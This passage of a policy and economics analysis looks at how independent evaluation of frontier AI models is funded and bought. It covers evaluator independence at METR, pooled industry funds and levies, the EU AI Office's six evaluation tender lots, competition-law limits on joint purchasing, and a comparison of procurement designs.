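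The size and access objections are strong. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot make Anthropic keep giving it access. The claim that these ties have made METR harmless fits its published work less well. In May 2026, METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In November, it thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

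METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. A sceptic could reply that criticising a survey carries little risk, and that METR's independence will remain unproven until it opposes a release worth billions of dollars. But METR may have been right about the risk. Published reports can't settle this, because nobody knows what an evaluator with the same access but less close to Anthropic would have concluded.

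The access auditors need can also make them less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that "auditors need access to people, primarily", since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also expects embedded auditors to become friends with the staff they are judging. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who warns that giving auditors desks and badges is likely to lead to "cultural capture".

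Sydney Von Arx, the critic of OpenAI's pilots, argues for closer ties. She told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and she objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. Anthropic also wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. Restricting conversations with employees might preserve an evaluator's detachment, but the evaluator would then have to trust the documents the developer selected. Rotating the evaluator's staff every year or two seems a better compromise, although each new team would have to learn the developer's systems.

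### What evaluators have asked for

In September 2026, after several AI executives called for embedded evaluation, more than 100 researchers and organisational leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI. They asked developers to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, full editorial control and direct contact with the company's board. They also asked that redactions be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

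Several of the letter's conditions affect how developers buy evaluations. One is that each developer embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements, which would rule out giving all the embedded work to one generalist. Another is that funding continue when an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions. A minimum guarantee over several years would meet that condition if the developer could not cancel it after a bad report.

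Evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, but this condition may also make it harder for them to survive. Large consultancies have other services to fall back on, though some customers for those services may be AI developers. Strict independence would therefore exclude some of the firms best able to withstand a shortage of evaluation work and favour small specialists, which need steadier funding.

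Evaluators have not been able to insist on their own minimum level of access. Two months after its chief executive signed the letter, Transluce accepted access at OpenAI that it describes as not comparable to "employee-like" access. Accepting may have been wise, since refusing could have left it with no access at all, but it shows how little a small organisation can demand when the developer can choose other assessors.

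Pooled demand could reduce this dependence. If a common body chose the evaluators, a firm that displeased one developer could keep its other work. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when plants could no longer choose them. A developer could still reject individual staff or delay access, so the body would need agreed rules on both. It would also need a fair procedure for dropping an evaluator, because a firm that lost its place in the pool might lose every client at once.

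### Which costs several developers can share

Methods are the easiest thing to reuse from one developer to the next. In its plans for 2026, METR (2025) proposed to assess each developer regularly and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. That requires asking broadly the same questions at every company, so METR has to develop most of the method only once. General training also carries over. A biologist who has learned how models fail can use that knowledge at the next developer, even if she can't use the first one's confidential information.

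Test suites carry over less completely from one developer to another. OpenAI says a modern model's performance depends on its "harness", the software around it that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. A firm that reuses a test with another developer may therefore have to adapt it and check that a low score is due to the model's limits and not a badly fitted harness.

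An evaluator that runs its own biology tests on finished models can spread most of its costs across developers, so the comparison with asphalt is still useful there. An embedded team spends most of its money on staff time and on learning one company's systems, and other developers can't use that work.

| Cost | Can several developers share it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for judging risk | Yes | Companies must provide comparable information |
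| General training | Yes | Staff may have to wait before joining a rival's evaluation |
| Tests built before a contract | Mostly | The evaluator has to fit them to each developer's software |
| Tests built under a contract | Sometimes | The developer may forbid commercial reuse |
| The evaluator's own security | Mostly | Developers may set different requirements |
| Negotiating access and redactions | Rarely | Developers would first have to adopt common terms |
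| Embedded staff time and cooling-off periods | No | Each client needs its own people or its own turn |
| Knowledge of a developer's systems and staff | No | It saves money only on later work for the same developer |

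## Plans for pooling the demand for AI evaluation

Tests of finished models are the easiest kind of evaluation for developers to buy together. Reformers have proposed several common funds, and the European Union now buys evaluations itself. The value of such a scheme to a specialised firm depends on who pays, who picks the evaluator, how the buyer divides the work, and whether anybody pays the firm's staff in a year with few orders.

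### A fund for the whole industry

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. The proposal is modelled on the TÜV, Germany's family of technical inspection bodies. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers.

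Each developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, which is in the same range as the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. If six companies each paid $10 million, the fund would have $60 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. If there are 300, $60 million is $200,000 per person, so even the lowest payments could fund much of the existing field, though they could not quickly double the number of people with the right skills.

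Because contributions would follow investment, the fund's income would not fall in a year when developers released few models, so it could pay teams to stand ready. But Koivula and Tlaie leave open whether evaluators would receive a retainer or a fee for each test. If they were paid per test, a specialised firm would still bear the risk of too few orders. The formula would also have to count rental costs, because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own. If investment in AI collapsed, the fund would shrink while evaluators still had staff to pay, unless the fund had built up reserves.

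The fund would admit evaluators that have strong security, approved methods and a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses. The last requirement is harder on new firms, which cannot build a record without work. The fund would also move evaluators to a different developer after a set period. Rotation harms a firm less under a common fund than under separate contracts, because the fund can assign the firm a new developer when it has to leave the old one. But rotation is impossible in a risk area with only one evaluator.

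Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Forum announced that fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund pays for research through grants, and an independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Rival developers have therefore already pooled money and let an outside organisation distribute it.

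That is a precedent for only part of the plan. A research grant pays for a new method or a paper, which can be delivered whenever it is ready, while a test of a new model has to finish before a release decision. A grant also doesn't oblige any developer to give the researcher access. The proposed fund would also use up $10 million in only two months.

The Forum's members may also be reluctant. According to the Frontier Model Forum's own account, developers decide when to involve an outside assessor and how deeply, and they often want different things from the assessment. An independent fund would take some of those decisions away from them. The members would have to agree on what to buy, because a biology firm saves little if six developers each want a different test.

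### Levies, insurers and legal duties

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but Anthropic still pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, one of the largest arrangements of the year. The table shows the form each option would probably take.

| Source of money | Who would pay | Who would choose the evaluator | Money available in a year with few tests |
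|---|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | All frontier developers | An industry body or an independent one | Steady, if the levy follows size or spending |
| Regulator-run pool | Developers, taxpayers or both | The regulator | Set by the regulator's budget |
| Insurance | Developers, through their premiums | Each insurer | Depends on how many policies insurers sell |
| Business users | Companies using AI in high-stakes work | The users or their regulator | Follows use of AI, not new releases |

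According to Brundage and colleagues, even a small levy could in some cases pay for a large expansion of auditing. A compulsory levy also prevents developers from opting out, as they can with a voluntary fund. A developer that opts out of a voluntary fund saves its contribution but still benefits if outside testing makes the public trust AI more. If one of six equal contributors left, the other five would each have to pay 20% more to keep the fund the same size, which would give them a stronger reason to leave.

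Under an insurance scheme, a developer would buy cover against harm caused by its models, and the insurer would hire an evaluator to help set the premium. Brundage and colleagues favour studying this option closely because an insurer loses money if its evaluator is too lenient. An insurer that covers four developers might also hire one cyber firm to test all four, which would pool their demand without any agreement between the developers.

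A biology specialist would probably gain less from insurance than a cyber specialist. Policies have a maximum payout, and an insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for careful study of the worst cases, which are the main concern of biology evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie also see insurance as a long-term prospect, because AI risks can be global and developers need clear legal liability before they have much to insure. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on those requests quickly, since an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay anyone to measure it.

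Legal duties can create demand without pooling it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers that sign it to independent outside evaluation, but, as Brundage and colleagues point out, only as far as they can find qualified assessors. If biology firms close for lack of work, developers can say that they found nobody suitable, and demand could fall further. If a buyer paid two biology firms to stay available, developers could no longer say this.

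In the United States, proposals for outside assessment have come from states, Congress, the executive and the industry itself (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). The state laws described earlier approve, register or require evaluators, but each developer still hires its own. Illinois's law may even encourage bundles set by the buyer, because a developer that needs one yearly audit of its catastrophic risks will probably hire one lead auditor, which will then subcontract the biology work. If the same lead auditor served three developers, it could give a single biology firm the work for all three. That firm would then have steady work, but it would depend on one customer, which might hire its own biologists.

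Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The federal bill would involve the government more directly by requiring developers of advanced AI to join an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Private evaluators would gain work if the department hired them, but would lose customers if its own staff did the testing.

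Any public buyer would also have trouble writing a specification that lasts. The Center for Democracy and Technology stresses that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still very difficult to build. A three-year contract for a fixed set of tests could give the buyer out-of-date results, but the evaluator would be unsure of its costs if the contract allowed changes.

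### Six lots at the European AI Office

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act, has come closest to putting evaluation work out to tender by risk area. It has few specialists of its own, as the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* suggests, so in 2025 it sought outside contractors. The Commission's tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* after the law, divides the work into six lots. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), an online post by an adviser on EU tenders, gives the value of each lot. The last column of the table assumes that every contract runs for three years.

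| Lot | Value | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | €0.60 million |
| Cyber attack | €2.00 million | €0.67 million |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.80 million | €0.60 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | €0.40 million |
| Social risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | €0.40 million |
| Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million | €0.36 million |

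The formal call in July 2025 put the total slightly higher, at €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the call on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports. Developers don't pay or choose the contractors. Since August 2026 developers have had to give the AI Office access to their models where necessary, so the contractors work for a buyer that can insist on access, while private evaluators have to negotiate for it.

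Each of the first five lots covers one kind of risk at every developer, the grouping that best suits a specialised firm. Firms could bid for a single lot, so a biology firm didn't have to offer cyber tests.

A group led by FAR.AI won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three more organisations as subcontractors. If the six shared the €600,000 a year equally, each would get €100,000, which might pay for one specialist. The real shares are surely unequal, but the contract can hardly support a permanent biology team at more than one or two of them. It usefully supplements other income. SecureBio (2026) already had a contract for similar evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it now has two public customers for the same expertise.

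The contracts offer some protection in a year when the AI Office investigates few models, because the first five lots include work it needs anyway: workshops on how harm might come about, new tests, a standard procedure for assessing risk, and regular briefings. More demanding work, such as experiments on how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, is "ad hoc and on demand". The notice sets no minimum volume for this work, so a contractor that keeps laboratory staff ready for it risks paying them when there is none.

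The new tests must stay private to the Commission, so a contractor probably can't sell the same test to a developer or another government.

FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation, which lets it spread some costs over two lots without a package bid. All bids were due on 25 August 2025, so FAR.AI had to set its price for the first lot before it knew whether its partners would win the other. This is a mild form of the exposure problem, and seems to be the clearest real case of it in AI evaluation so far.

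SamuelK warned that ordinary consultancies with little knowledge of AI safety tended to win EU tenders because they understood the paperwork. His rule of thumb was that an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner. He works for a company that helps bidders, so he had some interest in making tenders sound difficult, though he offered his help free of charge. The results were better than he feared. Specialists won the biology lot, and METR has a contract with the AI Office on loss of control. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped prepare the Code of Practice, won the work on social risks with the research organisation TNO, the group Algorithm Audit and several others.

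Technopolis's contract runs to the end of 2028, and FAR.AI's also lasts three years. A biology team that lost in 2025 may have to wait until 2029 to bid for the main contract again, much like an audit firm that fails to win work from English councils. But the contracts are so small that losing one would rarely force a firm to close. Even the entire loss-of-control lot is worth only a small fraction of METR's recent donations.

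### When rivals buy together

The AI Office can buy evaluations for the whole market because it is a public authority. A group of developers that did the same would have to consider competition law, which protects suppliers from collusion among buyers as well as customers from collusion among sellers.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement among rivals on what they will pay a supplier almost as severely as price-fixing by sellers. When rivals actually buy together, courts usually weigh the savings against the harm. Until 2023, the American competition authorities promised to leave joint purchasing in health care alone, except in extraordinary cases, if the group bought less than 35% of the product and spent less than 20% of its members' revenue on it. Developers spend a small share of their revenue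 on evaluation, but six of them together would account for well over 35% of the demand for testing frontier models. The authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, so developers cannot rely on either.

The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause problems if the members' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Leading AI developers would probably exceed both limits. That would not make a common fund illegal, but the developers might have to show that its benefits outweighed any harm to competition and that customers received a fair share of those benefits. The guidelines treat rivals that secretly coordinate what each will pay as a cartel, and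 distinguish them from an open purchasing group, which negotiates with suppliers on its members' behalf.

An evaluator with a sunk fixed cost would be especially vulnerable to a single buyer. In the earlier invented example, a biology firm has already spent 4 on staff and tests, and each contract costs it a further 1. If a fund were the only buyer and offered 1.2 per contract for six contracts, the firm would accept, because it would lose 2.8 instead of 4, but it would probably close before the next year. Six developers competing for the firm's time would find it harder to push the price so low.

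A fund whose managers wanted evaluators to survive would not behave like this, but a fund run by developers might if its managers had to meet a yearly budget or if some of the developers were happy to see less testing. It could also drop an evaluator that had embarrassed a member, which would look a lot like a boycott if rival developers made the decision together.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, as the Meridian Institute did for the AI Safety Fund. They say this "helps address" antitrust concerns, which seems about right. An independent administrator can keep each developer's release dates and test results from the others, and can choose evaluators without asking the developers. But it is still a single buyer. If developers decide how much money it gets, they can hold down evaluators' pay without discussing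 prices.

The fund would reduce this danger if it let developers buy extra tests elsewhere and let evaluators work for other customers, so that neither depended on it completely. It could also agree prices for several years, based on what a team costs. A legislature could go further by imposing a levy and having a public body spend it. The developers would then have no purchasing agreement among themselves to defend.

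In a narrow field, the evaluator may have more bargaining power than the buyer, as audit firms did when English councils ran short of auditors. A fund therefore has its own reason to keep at least two firms in each risk area.

### Four designs compared

The invented example also allows a rough comparison of the main designs. Suppose six developers each want one biology test a year at the original price of 2.5, or 15 in total, and two biology firms with the costs given above can do the work.

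If the buyer awards every kind of test as a single bundle to one winner, the two biology firms have to join rival teams. The firm on the winning team does all six biology tests and makes 5 (assuming its team passes on the full price), and the other loses 4. A separate biology lot with one winner gives the same figures, but neither firm needs a partner or has to compete with a generalist that ties biology to other work. If the buyer instead gives each firm three tests, each makes 0.5.

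If a common fund draws one of two firms at random for each of six tests, the chance that each firm gets exactly three is only 20 in 64. In the other 44 cases (69%), one firm gets fewer than three and makes a loss. The fund can avoid this by picking three of the tests at random for one firm and giving the other firm the rest. Developers still could not choose their evaluator, so the change would not reduce independence.

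With the capacity payments described earlier (4 a year for each firm, plus 1.17 per test), the fund would still spend 15 on six tests. If developers order only four tests, two from each firm, each firm loses 1 at a price of 2.5 per test. Under capacity payments, each makes a profit of about 0.3, and the fund pays 12.7 instead of 10. If developers order eight tests, the fund pays 17.4 instead of 20. The guarantee therefore costs buyers more in years with few tests and less in years with many, so it need not cost them more over time.

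| Design | Risk of loss for a biology firm | Survival of specialists | Confidentiality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bundle for one firm | High | Poor, unless the winner subcontracts | One firm learns about every risk at every developer | Weak if developers pick the firm |
| Lots by risk area across developers | High with one winner, lower with two | Good with two winners in each area | Each firm learns about one risk at every developer | Depends on who runs the tender |
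| Common fund with assigned evaluators | High with random draws, lower with equal shares | Good with equal shares | The fund can send different firms to rival developers | Strong if developers do not control the fund |
| Capacity payments with a minimum guarantee | Lowest | Good for chosen firms, poor for newcomers | The payments can cover separate teams | Strong if nobody can cancel them after a bad report |

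Confidentiality conflicts with saving money. A fund could send one biology firm to OpenAI, Google and Meta and another to Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, so that neither learned the secrets of all six. Each firm could still spread its fixed cost over three tests. If the fund split the six developers among four biology firms, some firms would get only one test each, and a price of 2.5 would not cover their costs.

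A common fund could also make it safer for an evaluator to depend on a single payer. Brundage and colleagues explain that other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence. Under a 10% limit, six frontier developers could supply at most 60% of an evaluator's revenue, and the firm would have to find the rest elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that frontier AI may need a higher limit. A common fund could supply all of an evaluator's revenue, but the fund would gain nothing from a lenient report as long as the developers did not control it.

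The four designs can also be combined. A fund could divide its work by risk area, choose two firms for each area and pay both to keep a team ready. In the example, this combination protects specialised firms better than any other, but it also pays a weak firm as reliably as a good one. Gujarat's regulator-backed scheme dealt with a similar problem by repeating some of the auditors' measurements. An AI fund could have the second biology firm repeat part of the first firm's work, although two firms that depend on the same fund for income might be reluctant to criticise each other.

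New firms would find it hard to enter the market while two others held guaranteed places. A fund of $60 million a year could set aside a tenth of its money for trial contracts with newcomers. That $6 million would be about twice what Redwood Research spent in 2024, and enough for several small teams to build the track record they would need for a guaranteed place.
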